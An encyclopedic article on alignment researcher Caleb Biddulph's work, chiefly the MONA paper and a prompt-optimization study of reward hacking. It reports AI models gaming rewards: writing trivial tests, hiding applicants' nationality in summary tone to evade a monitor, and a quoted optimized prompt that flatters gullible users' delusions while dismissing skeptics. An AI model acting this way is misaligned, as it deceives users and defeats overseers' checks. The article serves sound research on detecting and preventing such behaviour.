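# Caleb Biddulph: career, experiments and writing on AI alignment

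## Career and the public record

Caleb Biddulph is an early-career researcher in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. While working as a software engineer at Google, Biddulph co-authored a 2025 paper with Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, on a training method called MONA. Biddulph was then first author of a study of prompt optimization in the MATS research program. Both projects address the problem that an AI system can learn to score well in training through behavior nobody wanted, and people may not notice. MONA changes the training so that it no longer rewards certain schemes of this kind. Prompt optimization stores what a model learns as written instructions, which a person can read and edit. Since at least November 2022, Biddulph has also posted on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of alignment.

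### The ideas behind the work

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system, usually called an agent, by rewarding some of its behavior to make that behavior more likely. The agent takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many rounds, an algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to favor the actions that have led to the largest total reward. Because the algorithm uses the total and not just the next reward, a chess program can learn to give up a piece now for a win thirty moves later. For a language model, the action may be a written answer or a piece of code, and the reward may come from a human rating, a second model that imitates such ratings, or an automatic test.

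Reward hacking means getting a high reward through behavior the designer did not want. A child paid one coin for every toy put back in the box may empty the box and refill it several times, which raises the count of toys put away (the observed reward) but not the tidiness the parent had in mind (the intended reward). *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to a mismatch between what designers intend and what they manage to specify. A good conversation, unlike a win at chess, has no clear definition, and language models trained on human ratings can become sycophantic, telling users what they would like to hear. The usual remedy is to change the reward, which works only if somebody notices the bad behavior.

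A language model's chain of thought is the text it writes as reasoning before its answer. If the model writes out a plan to fool a test, a reader can catch it, but the text does not reliably record what produced the answer. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), one of the projects that MATS lists, Arcuschin and colleagues gave six language models hiring, loan and university admission decisions, and varied one feature of the applications at a time. Features such as fluency in Spanish or the formality of the writing shifted the decisions by statistically significant amounts, but the models' stated reasoning did not cite them as grounds.

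### Cornell and the bandits paper

The outline of Biddulph's career comes from Biddulph's own forum profile, which lists roles in reverse chronological order without dates. The earliest is president of Cornell Effective Altruism, a Cornell University group in the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. The presidency is self-reported, but the connection with Cornell is better supported, since the earliest research paper in the record lists Biddulph's affiliation as the university's Department of Computer Science.

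That paper, *Bandits with costly reward observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023), appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. The same four authors presented a version at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2022. Aaron Tucker is the first author and Thorsten Joachims the last. Biddulph and Claire Wang are listed between them in alphabetical order and marked as equal contributors, so the author list does not show which results are Biddulph's.

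A bandit problem is named after the slot machine. In each round, a learner picks one of several options, called arms, and each arm pays out at random around an average the learner does not know. The learner has to balance trying unfamiliar arms to learn about them against picking the arm that has paid best so far. Researchers measure performance by regret, which is the expected reward lost over all rounds compared with always picking the best arm. In the standard problem the learner sees every payout for free, but in content moderation a person has to check whether the system was right to leave a message up, and that person's time costs money. Tucker and colleagues therefore have the learner choose in each round both which arm to pick and whether to pay a known cost $c$, which is added to the regret, to see the result.

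Their main result is that any algorithm's worst-case regret over $T$ rounds must grow at least as fast as $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, whereas good algorithms for the ordinary problem achieve growth of about $T^{1/2}$. If the run becomes a thousand times longer, regret rises about 32-fold at the ordinary rate and 100-fold at the new one. Multiplying $c$, the cost of a look, by eight only doubles the bound.

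A simple method reaches this rate. Take an ordinary bandit algorithm whose regret after $n$ observed rounds is at most $K\sqrt{n}$, for some constant $K$, which is an average of $K/\sqrt{n}$ per round. Assume that it does no worse than this average once it stops looking. The total regret is then at most

$$cn + \frac{TK}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The first term is the total penalty for observing results and rises with $n$. The second is the loss from bad choices and falls with $n$. Their sum is smallest at $n = (TK/2c)^{2/3}$, where it is proportional to $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. So the learner can calculate at the start how many results to observe, observe them first, and then stop observing.

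This recipe spends as much on feedback for an easy problem as for a hard one. Tucker and colleagues also give an adaptive algorithm, Worth-it-Width. If nothing else in the setting changes, a learner following a fixed rule never resumes paying for feedback once it has stopped, because it gets no new information that could change its decision. The algorithm therefore only has to decide when to stop. Telling apart two arms whose averages differ by $\Delta$ takes a number of observations proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, up to a logarithmic factor, while settling on the wrong arm loses at most $T\Delta$ in reward. When the difference is smaller than roughly $(c/T)^{1/3}$, that loss is less than the cost of the observations needed to avoid it, so the algorithm commits to an arm. For problems where the circumstances vary from round to round, they propose a heuristic that can ask for feedback in some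 circumstances and not in others.

The paper's authors call the problem highly relevant to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems when good human judgments are hard to get, though the paper is not about alignment as such. It assumes that a judgment, once obtained, gives the true reward. In his later projects, Biddulph drops that assumption and studies what happens when the reward is wrong.

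Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) later extended the problem in *The Price of Knowledge*, letting the cost of observation vary by action. They show that a learner trying to minimize regret can do its observing in an initial exploration phase without any loss. *The Price of Knowledge* cites the 2023 paper as earlier work on the model and describes the existing literature as mostly limited to a finite set of arms with one uniform cost.

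### Google and a paper of uncertain authorship

For the period after Cornell, Biddulph's profile lists a job as a software engineer at Google Gemini, the part of the company that builds its Gemini language models, and part-time work with Google DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team on the MONA paper. It gives no start or end date for the job. Farquhar and colleagues confirm the collaboration in the paper, where they list Biddulph under Google DeepMind and credit Biddulph with the experiments in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares.

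Google DeepMind's publication page dates the paper on MONA by Farquhar and colleagues January 22, 2025, and the International Conference on Machine Learning published it later that year. The work was therefore ready to publish some months before Biddulph's MATS cohort of summer 2025, so he did not join it through MATS.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, June 2025) lists a Caleb Biddulph as the fourth of seven authors. This is probably the same person, since the name is uncommon and the subject is close to Biddulph's other work, but the paper does not confirm it. It gives an affiliation, the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, for three of the seven, and none for Biddulph. An online computer science bibliography lists the paper under *Caleb Biddulph* with the bandits paper and MONA, but that grouping may only reflect a shared name.

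The paper tests whether the gains that language models make from RL carry over to subjects outside the training data. The authors first compared 18 publicly available models with their pre-RL versions on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes law, finance and medicine. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points on subjects that the training had covered, but fell by an average of 3.19 points on other subjects. Results on those other subjects varied widely, with six of the 18 models improving and three losing more than 20 points.

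Those models differed in many ways besides their training subjects, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single area. None showed a statistically significant improvement across all the areas it had not trained on combined. Training on mathematics helped with programming, but neither mathematics nor programming training helped with the knowledge-intensive questions. The work appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

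### MATS and the Astra fellowship

MATS is an independent research and education program that pairs people new to the field with established mentors in AI alignment, governance and security. Each cohort does research for 12 weeks in Berkeley, California, and selected participants can continue for another six to 12 months in London. Biddulph names Micah Carroll as mentor. Carroll had earlier co-written a study of manipulation and deception in language models trained on user feedback, a problem closely related to reward hacking. MATS confirms Biddulph's participation by listing Biddulph as the fellow on Biddulph and Carroll's prompt optimization study.

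Biddulph's MATS cohort is less clear. Biddulph's profile lists "MATS 8.1", while the February 2026 announcement of *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* places the work in the MATS 8.0 cohort of summer 2025. The label 8.1 might refer to the London extension, but the dates are evidence against a full extension. Twelve weeks starting in June end around the beginning of September, and even the shortest extension would then run to about the end of February 2026, when Biddulph had probably already started the next position, in Berkeley.

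Biddulph describes the Astra Fellowship position as work with Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, on "high-stakes control methods". Control is the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against the people in charge of them. Constellation runs the fellowship as a funded, in-person program at a research center in Berkeley, where senior researchers supervise fellows' projects. Constellation lists five people from Redwood Research among its mentors, but Biddulph does not say which of them, if any, supervises the work. Constellation's description of the program does not name Biddulph, so the source for this role is Biddulph's profile.

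The dates are also inferred. Biddulph held the title in March 2026, which fits the cohort that began on January 5. That cohort's main period ended on March 31, with an extension to the end of June. Biddulph still used the title in June, so either the extension applied or the profile was out of date. The next cohort runs from September 2026 to February 2027, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*. Biddulph could have joined it, moved to a permanent post or left the program, but the public record does not show which. As of December 2026, the fellowship is Biddulph's last known position.

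## The MONA paper and the gridworld experiments

The MONA paper lists Biddulph as the fifth of its seven authors and credits him with designing and running the gridworld experiments, work that David Lindner managed. The method came from others. Rohin Shah and Sebastian Farquhar set the project's goals, and Farquhar led the team and wrote most of the paper. Lindner led the theoretical work and an experiment in which a language model writes its own tests, while Vikrant Varma led another on loan applications. Both language-model experiments last only two steps, so the paper's evidence about longer plans comes from the gridworld.

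### From ordinary RL to MONA

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which no single step is enough to carry out the hack. Such hacks are hard to catch because an early step can spoil the check on a later one.

In ordinary RL, training favors, in each state $s_i$, the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\dots+\gamma^{T-i}r_T\right].$$

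Here $i$ is the current step, $T$ is the last step and $r(s_i,a)$ is the observed reward for taking action $a$ now. The terms $r_{i+1}$ to $r_T$ are the observed rewards for the later steps, in which the agent follows its policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the ways the episode might unfold. Because later rewards count, training can reinforce an action whose only use is to set up a hack.

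MONA drops the later rewards and favors the action with the highest value of

$$r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a).$$

The first term, $r^I$, is the immediate reward. The second, $r^A$, is the approval reward, an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be, made without seeing its outcome. The overseer can be a person, a trained model or a research team. The optimization horizon is the number of steps whose rewards count when training reinforces an action. It is one step for MONA and the whole episode for ordinary RL. A MONA agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns them because the overseer approves of the individual steps.

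The paper's Theorem 3.1 identifies what agents trained with ordinary RL and with MONA have an incentive to control. Its proof uses a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training. In ordinary RL, an action affects every later state and the reward from each state counts, so the agent has an incentive to control all future states and rewards. Under MONA, later rewards do not count, so the agent has an incentive to control only the next state, the immediate reward and the approval.

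So a MONA agent can still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer. The theorem also assumes that approval does not depend on later events. If the overseer waits to see what happens before judging an action, later states affect the approval, and the agent again has an incentive to control them.

Two further theorems concern performance. If the approval reward equals the future reward that the best policy would collect, the MONA agent acts optimally. If it equals the future reward that some expert would collect, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because at every step it picks the best action on the assumption that the expert takes over afterward. Both theorems measure performance by the observed reward, so approval based on the best policy for a flawed reward would teach the agent to exploit the flaw.

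### Camera Dropbox

Biddulph's gridworld, Camera Dropbox, is based on a toy problem that Stuart Armstrong posted online in 2015. An agent moves around a 4×4 grid and can push two boxes. The bottom-left corner is a hole, and a camera at the other end of the bottom row points toward it. The designer wants the agent to push one box into the hole. When the camera sees a box go in, the episode ends, which normally limits the agent to one box. But a box left in the bottom row blocks the camera's view, and the agent can then push both boxes into the hole. Each episode starts from a random position in which neither box touches the edge and both can reach the hole, and it lasts at most 50 steps.

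The observed reward is +1 for each box in the hole. The intended reward, which the agent never sees, is +1 for the first box and −1 for each later one. Every step also carries a penalty of 0.01, to encourage the agent to finish quickly.

Suppose, for illustration, that an honest run takes six steps, and a run that blocks the camera and scores both boxes takes 15. The honest run earns $1-0.06=0.94$. The other earns $2-0.15=1.85$ in observed reward, though its intended reward is $1-1=0$ before the step penalty. An agent that maximizes total observed reward will therefore block the camera.

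The one-step agent considers only the sum of each move's immediate reward and approval. In the main experiments, approval is the future intended reward that a well-behaved policy would collect after the move. A useful first move leaves five steps to go, so its approval is 0.95. A move toward blocking the camera might leave seven steps to go, so its approval would be 0.93. Each move also has a penalty of 0.01, which makes the totals 0.94 and 0.92, so the agent makes the useful move. The reward for the second box would affect the agent's choice only if it were already one push away from scoring that box.

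Most of the experiments determined the agent's behavior with value iteration, an algorithm that works backward from the end of an episode to calculate the best action in each state. Stopping the calculation after $M$ rounds gives an agent with an optimization horizon of $M$ steps. This let the experimenters try every horizon from MONA's single step to the 50 steps of ordinary RL.

### What the gridworld experiments found

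With perfect approval, the one-step agent did not learn to block the camera. Longer horizons made camera-blocking more common.

To imitate a less reliable overseer, the experimenters added random noise to the approval values. At one setting the noise had a standard deviation of 0.9, 45 times the gap between the two moves in the example above. As noise increased, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, presumably because a longer horizon let it take into account the actual reward for a box within reach. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without any hacking at some horizons. The experimenters could identify those horizons because they knew the intended reward, which a designer with a flawed reward would not know.

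With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided the hack better than an agent with very noisy approval. This fits the paper's account, in which the short horizon prevents hacking and the approval makes the agent competent. The result also means that an unreliable overseer can be worse for safety than no overseer.

The next test replaced value iteration with a small neural network trained by PPO, a widely used RL algorithm. The MONA version splits each recorded episode into single steps and adds the approval reward to each step before training. Over 10 trials of each method, ordinary PPO learned to block the camera, while MONA learned to push in one box. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the MONA team's released data. The ordinary agents hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%,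 while the MONA agents hacked it in 0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

To test whether MONA agents avoid the hack only because they never come across it, the experimenters started training from a policy that always hacked. MONA removed the behavior and taught the intended one in about as many steps as it needed from scratch, so a lack of exposure cannot explain why these agents avoided the hack. The paper plots the best of three trials by observed reward and describes the other two as similar.

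On larger grids, the honest route and the hack both took more steps and so needed longer horizons, but the overall pattern stayed the same. In another variant, the grid held four partly transparent boxes, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without leading to hacking. A designer who does not know how many steps the easiest hack takes has to guess, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend guessing conservatively.

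Because value iteration calculates the best action exactly, the difference between short and long horizons cannot be due to poor training. But the approval came from a policy computed with the intended reward, so it already reflected the correct way to do the task. The agent also could not persuade or deceive the simulated overseer. The gridworld therefore cannot show whether people could give good enough approval for a task they do not know how to do. Farquhar and colleagues call this environment "actually toy" in their post about the paper, and explain that they used it because long episodes were too hard to set up with language models.

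### The language-model experiments

Biddulph's co-authors tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, in two settings where ordinary RL and MONA received the same rewards. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. The model trained with ordinary RL learned to write the same trivial test ten times, then code that passed it without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on hidden, high-quality ones. In the second setting, the model summarized a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone, while a monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time and the applicant's finances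 only 70% of the time. The model trained with ordinary RL scored almost perfectly by describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The MONA model achieved about the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality on an application barely affected its results. Hacking returned when the researchers based approval on outcomes. They had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The model being trained learned to sway the copy through the tone of its summaries.

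The monitor mattered less than this setup suggests. In a revision about three months after the first release, Farquhar and colleagues reported that in one run they had accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information in the tone of its summaries. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before RL began, so training reinforced the indirect method instead. In *Optimization around Control*, a talk about the paper, Farquhar warned that systems can learn to hide their reasoning when rewarded both for doing a task and for avoiding some behavior, and he proposed changing how those rewards are structured. The reversed run suggests that removing the penalty would not be enough.

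The revision also examined whether the loan hack needed two steps. Early in training, the summaries worked well on an untrained copy of the model, so a slanted summary alone was enough for the hack. Later, the trained model became better than the copy at reading its own summaries. Ordinary RL first found a single-step hack, then a better one that depended on coordination between the steps.

### Objections and replies

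MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the test-writing experiment, the model sometimes wrote code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. This did not increase its reward in the end, but only because the reward penalized long code. Farquhar and colleagues reply that single steps are easier to judge than long plans. They recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate and combining MONA with other oversight methods. They concede that safe steps might have to be very short for a very capable system, and that nobody knows how short they would have to be.

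A second drawback is weaker performance, because an agent that learns only what its overseer can foresee will miss good strategies that no human would recognize. The paper's example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played and experts first took for a blunder. Biddulph has also discussed the move in a forum post. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback and do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they would first try better monitoring. They see a use for it when people can no longer trust their own evaluations of the results. The theorem about experts also permits an agent to outperform its overseer, though by less than ordinary RL might allow.

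MONA also does not guarantee that an agent will not hack. A first step that looks good in itself can also set up a hack, which the agent may then exploit. The MONA paper argues that stumbling on a hack is much less likely, and less dangerous, than searching for one. That is plausible for long and complicated hacks, but it is a judgment rather than a proven result. Longer horizons also do not always bring more reward. In a small decision problem in the paper, an agent looking one step ahead earns 91 points in total, while an agent looking two steps ahead earns −91, because it chooses a path that is attractive at first but disastrous later.

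Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a broader case in *Arguments Against Myopic Training* (2020). Ngo argued that training an agent on one step at a time does not make it think one step at a time. If approval reflects long-term consequences, an agent that predicts approval well will probably learn to reason about those consequences too. Ngo also pointed out that any approval function $A(s,a)$ has an equivalent reward function,

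$$R(s,a)=A(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}A(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ ranges over the actions available there. Ordinary RL on $R$ favors the same actions as one-step training on $A$, so in principle approval adds nothing that a reward could not provide. In practice, Ngo argued, it makes the supervisor's job harder. If an agent sends an email, ordinary RL can wait for the reply and then assign a reward, while a supervisor giving approval has to judge the email when the agent sends it.

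Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, agreed that one-step training need not produce short-sighted thinking, but replied that a small human error in a reward can make a catastrophic plan worthwhile, while a small error in approval probably will not, because the supervisor would still have to approve the plan's steps. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a related worry, that an agent with long-term goals of its own might use a single step to commit its future self to them. They write that their training does not reward this but does not rule it out.

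The language-model results support Shah's side of this dispute, since the same imperfect feedback led to hacking under ordinary RL and to better behavior under MONA. The gridworld results are not evidence against Ngo's point about the burden on supervisors, because the approval there came from the intended reward. A designer who had that reward could use it for ordinary RL and would not need MONA.

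The main difficulty therefore remains how to produce approval in practice. Farquhar and colleagues rank the options by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer approves only actions that would help the overseer finish the task personally. In the next, which is less restrictive and is used in the main experiments, the overseer predicts how useful an action will be if the agent carries on. In the third, the overseer simulates what would follow. In the last, the overseer waits for the real result, and MONA becomes ordinary RL.

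Heath, an independent researcher, began to test this range in Camera Dropbox by replacing the perfect overseer with a learned one. One simple classifier estimated how likely an action was to be part of intended behavior, another estimated how likely it was to be part of hacking, and the difference between the estimates served as approval. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original PPO experiments, and most settings were run only once. Heath acknowledges that an agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to hack it. The absence of hacking may therefore reflect too little training. The classifiers also had to learn from examples of hacking, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the overseer cannot recognize hacking.

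## Experiments on making learned reward hacking readable

MONA is meant to stop a model from learning certain hacks. In the next project, Biddulph let a system learn the hack and tried to make what it learned readable. Biddulph and Carroll announced *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* in February 2026 and released a revised version that June. Their premise is that RL stores what a model learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and that nobody can read a strategy from them.

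The usual substitute is to monitor the chain of thought, but Biddulph and Carroll give several reasons why this may fail. Some models answer without writing any reasoning, and future ones may reason in a form people cannot follow. A model also does not have to write out a decision it can make in a single pass through its network. Cheating on a programming task takes planning, which usually shows in the text, but a chatbot can decide to flatter a user without visible deliberation. Monitoring covers only the inputs that have come up so far, so it can miss a hack on rare inputs. Detecting a hack also does not provide a way to edit it out of the model.

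Their alternative is prompt optimization, which raises the reward by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task, without changing the model's weights. Any new strategy must therefore come from that text.

### How the optimizer works

The study uses GEPA, a prompt optimizer that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in *GEPA* (2025). One language model, the executor, does the task, and another, the optimizer, rewrites the executor's instructions.

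GEPA keeps a pool of prompts, starting with a single simple one. In each round, it picks a prompt from the pool and runs the executor on a small batch of training examples. A reward function scores the answers. The optimizer receives the prompt, answers and scores, and writes a new version based on which instructions appear to have helped or hurt. GEPA then runs the executor on the same batch with the new prompt. If the average score improves, GEPA adds the new prompt to the pool and scores it on a separate validation set. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on that set.

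GEPA chooses which prompt to rewrite based on which prompts do best on each validation problem. It discards any prompt that another one beats on every problem, then picks among the rest at random, favoring those that do best on more problems. Always picking the prompt with the best average can stall the search, because that prompt may be hard to improve further. Suppose prompt X scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three problems, and prompt Y scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. Y has the higher average, but X is best on two of the three problems, so GEPA picks X two thirds of the time.

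This rule could help GEPA find hacks that work only on some inputs. GEPA can still rewrite a prompt that exploits one kind of example, even if the prompt's average score is low.

### Three flawed rewards

Biddulph and Carroll tested the method in three settings, each with a reward that they had deliberately made exploitable.

Hinted MMLU uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge. Half the questions come with a hint that points to a wrong answer. In one version, the hint is a fake piece of Python code that appears to grade the response against that answer. The observed reward favors following the hint when there is one and answering correctly when there isn't. Suppose a model knows 80% of the answers and its mistakes never happen to match a hint. If it answers honestly, it is right on 80% of all questions but earns the observed reward on only 40%, because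 it gets no reward on the hinted ones. Following every hint would raise the share of questions rewarded to 90% and lower its accuracy to 40%.

In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas. The model also sees "memories" of each user's past conversations, which show whether the user follows AI advice uncritically or tends to check it. The observed reward favors agreement only with the trusting users, so the model earns the most reward by identifying gullible users and encouraging their delusions. The setting draws on Carroll's earlier research into models trained on user feedback, and imitates one way such training could produce selective flattery.

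In Word Chain, the model links words through common phrases, as in ROCK, ROLL, DICE ("rock and roll", "roll the dice"), and then criticizes its own chain. A second language model grades the links and also reads the criticism. If the model admits that a link is weak, the grader may reject that link, so the model gets a higher reward by insisting that its chain is correct.

### Prompts compared with chains of thought

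Biddulph and Carroll compared prompted models with RL-trained models that hacked about as often, checking whether the prompted models' system prompts described the hack and whether the RL-trained models' chains of thought mentioned it. They report that prompts that led to frequent hacking described it in "a significant majority of cases", while the RL-trained models' reasoning mentioned it less consistently. The result held in all three settings. The text of their announcement gives no exact rates, sample sizes or model names, so it doesn't show how large the difference was.

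The gap was widest in Targeted Sycophancy, judging by their description. The RL-trained models' reasoning only sometimes stated that they did not believe the user's idea, and very rarely mentioned treating users differently according to trust. With GEPA, both the system prompt and the executor's chain of thought explained the strategy clearly.

The authors chose these settings because a model can hack in them without reasoning about it first, so they expected the chain of thought to reveal the least there. The comparison is therefore not evidence that prompts reveal more than reasoning in programming tasks, where hacks take planning. A system prompt also has to work for every input, so it tends to contain general rules, whereas a chain of thought only has to lead to one answer. This makes system prompts more useful for finding a policy of treating some users worse than others, since no single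 conversation would reveal it.

### Editing out the hack

One of the optimized prompts from Targeted Sycophancy instructs the model to search the user's memories and classify the user as a "Skeptic", who consults professionals, cross-checks facts or follows regulations, or a "Believer", who acts on advice without review. The model should call a Skeptic's suspicion a delusion, a stress reaction or a thinking error, but confirm a Believer's suspicion and cite hidden technology or covert surveillance. One sample answer for a Skeptic is that no scientific evidence supports the idea that the tiles at home are tracking people. The matching answer for a Believer is that industrial surveillance is real, with a recommendation to use signal-blocking pouches.

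These rules are hard to spot in the original prompt because they are mixed with instructions about bold type, paragraph length and tone. Biddulph and Carroll developed a method to automatically remove instructions that do not contribute to the reward. The shortened prompt contains little besides the sorting rule and the two kinds of response.

They call the next step prompt sanitization: deleting the parts that describe reward hacking and keeping the rest. In this example, the deletions cover the search through the memories, both user types, the response for Believers and the advice to use encryption or shielding. What remains directs the model to point out the lack of scientific evidence, to cite psychology, neuroscience, stress and fatigue, and to recommend something professional, such as therapy. (The example combines shortening and sanitization for illustration. The experiments did not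 combine them in this way, and a language model did the sanitizing.)

Sanitization generally lowered the observed reward, raised the intended reward and reduced hacking, as one would expect if an optimized prompt mixes useful advice with exploits and the edit removes mostly the exploits. The reverse pattern, in which an update raises the observed reward while an independent measure of quality falls, is a warning sign that Wahi describes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026).

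The sanitized prompt instructs the model to treat all users the way the original instructed it to treat Skeptics. This suits a test in which users ask about false or speculative ideas, but it could also lead a model to dismiss a user whose suspicion is correct. Anyone who edits such a prompt therefore needs to test how the model behaves with the edited version, as well as check that the objectionable sentences are gone.

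### Learning from an RL-trained teacher

GEPA may miss strategies that RL would find, because it makes a few large changes to a text while RL makes many small changes to the weights. In two of the three settings, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as RL. By contrast, Agrawal and colleagues had reported that GEPA beat GRPO, a common RL algorithm for language models, by 6% on average across six tasks and by as much as 20%, while using up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

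Those results do not contradict each other. Agrawal and colleagues gave GRPO 24,000 trial runs, and their optimizer could receive written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages, as well as a score. Wahi notes that the results of other comparisons have varied by task, and proposes testing efficiency, the quality of feedback and the range of behavior a method can reach as separate explanations. The range of behavior matters most for safety, because if RL does better by using strategies that can't be expressed in words, those strategies may include a hack.

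Biddulph and Carroll narrowed the gap by training a teacher model with RL on the same task and giving its answers to the optimizer as examples. The optimizer can then search for instructions that would lead the untrained executor to answer the same way. This improved GEPA's performance even when the optimizer was not given the teacher's chain of thought, so the approach might work with a teacher whose reasoning is unintelligible or absent.

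In a later forum discussion, Biddulph described the study as an effective way to get a language model to put into words reasoning it can do in a single pass. Another researcher objected that the method does not test whether a model can describe its own internal processes, because the optimizer writes the prompt. The objection is sound, because a prompt that reproduces a teacher's behavior shows only that the stated rule is enough to produce that behavior. The teacher may follow a different rule that gives the same results on the examples.

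Biddulph has suggested a follow-up that comes closer to what the objector wanted. It would train a model on various tasks, then train it to write prompts that get an untrained copy of itself to do them. If the trained model saw each question, it could cheat by writing the answer into the prompt, so Biddulph proposes requiring it to write one fixed prompt for all questions without seeing any of them.

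### What a readable prompt can leave out

An optimized prompt may leave out a hack that the executor already performs, since an instruction to do it would add no reward. This happened in an early version of Word Chain, where the user's message asked for an assessment "with a ruthlessly critical eye" but the executor often wrote no criticism at all, even before optimization. The experimenters fixed this by asking instead for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. They concluded that anyone measuring whether a training task encourages hacking might have to start with a model that does not already hack, which is a serious restriction for models that have already been through a lot of RL. The shortening method could make the problem worse, because it may remove sentences that describe what the executor does anyway, since they add nothing to the reward.

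In a few cases, the sanitizing model deleted the main description of a hack but left harmless-looking phrases that still caused hacking, though less than before. In Hinted MMLU, telling the executor that it was a "logic engine" built to interact with a grading script made it copy answers from the fake script more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, a suggestion to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the executor support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Examples of hacked answers can have the same effect without any explicit instruction. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful human could probably spot such remnants, since each optimization run produces only one prompt, but they did not test this with human reviewers.

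A case in Wahi suggests that this would sometimes be difficult. One system looked for defects and explained its findings, and an automatic judge assessed the explanations. A change to the system's prompt raised the share the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had only adopted vocabulary that the judge favored, and the system's precision in finding defects did not change. That prompt would read as advice about word choice, so a sanitizer looking for misconduct might well keep it. Wahi's distinction between limits on the text and limits on behavior also applies here, since a one-line edit can change a model's behavior substantially, while a long addition may do very little.

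Wahi describes a separate incident in which corrupted feedback labels led to the removal of correct compliance rules from a prompt. Sanitization cannot repair this damage because the final prompt contains nothing objectionable to delete. A reviewer would have to compare the prompt with earlier versions, which is at least possible because prompts are text. An error in a shared prompt can also do more harm than a single bad answer because it affects every later task that uses the prompt.

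One reader of the announcement recommended running the optimizer several times with different random seeds to see whether it produces similar prompts. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) gives a reason to do so. Its experimenters used text optimization to recover a description of what a set of training data would teach a model. They had selected the data with a prompt calling for extreme sycophancy. With one small model, three runs produced prompts that scored 1.0, 0.9 and 0.0 in an audit. The highest-scoring prompt told the model to agree with everything the user said, while the one that scored 0.0 asked for mean remarks. The task differs from Biddulph's, but a single run could have identified the wrong trait.

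The same reader asked how to describe what the prompt fails to capture, and proposed comparing the average internal activity of the RL-trained model with that of the prompted one. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks such activity into simpler components, might then show what differs. If this revealed something important, the experimenters could describe it in the prompt and run GEPA again. Biddulph replied that these ideas were worth trying, but he was not sure how analyzing what the prompt missed would work.

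Some researchers try to deal with unwanted behavior directly in the model's weights. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) proposes a method called GRAFT, which uses a monitor's verdicts to choose which of the model's parameters to update during training, while keeping the ordinary RL reward. When the experimenters instead lowered the reward for hacks that simple programmed monitors detected, the models avoided those hacks but still learned the ones the monitors missed. GRAFT does not require anyone to put a strategy into words, but unlike prompt optimization, it produces no list of instructions for a person to check.

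### Imitative generalization and legible learning

Another reader pointed out that the study resembles imitative generalization, a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and knew of no earlier experiments on it. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains the idea with a classifier of dog breeds. If every husky in the training data is standing on snow, a neural network may learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky". Written out as an instruction, that rule would strike a person as silly. The proposal is therefore to search for the written instructions $z$ with the highest value of

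$$\log P_H(z)+\sum_i \log P_H(y_i\mid x_i,z).$$

Here $P_H(z)$ is how plausible people find the instructions, and $P_H(y_i\mid x_i,z)$ is how likely they think the label $y_i$ is for the picture $x_i$ if the instructions are right. The first term lowers the score of the rule about snow, and the second raises the score of instructions that fit the data. People then use the highest-scoring instructions to label new pictures, including huskies on grass.

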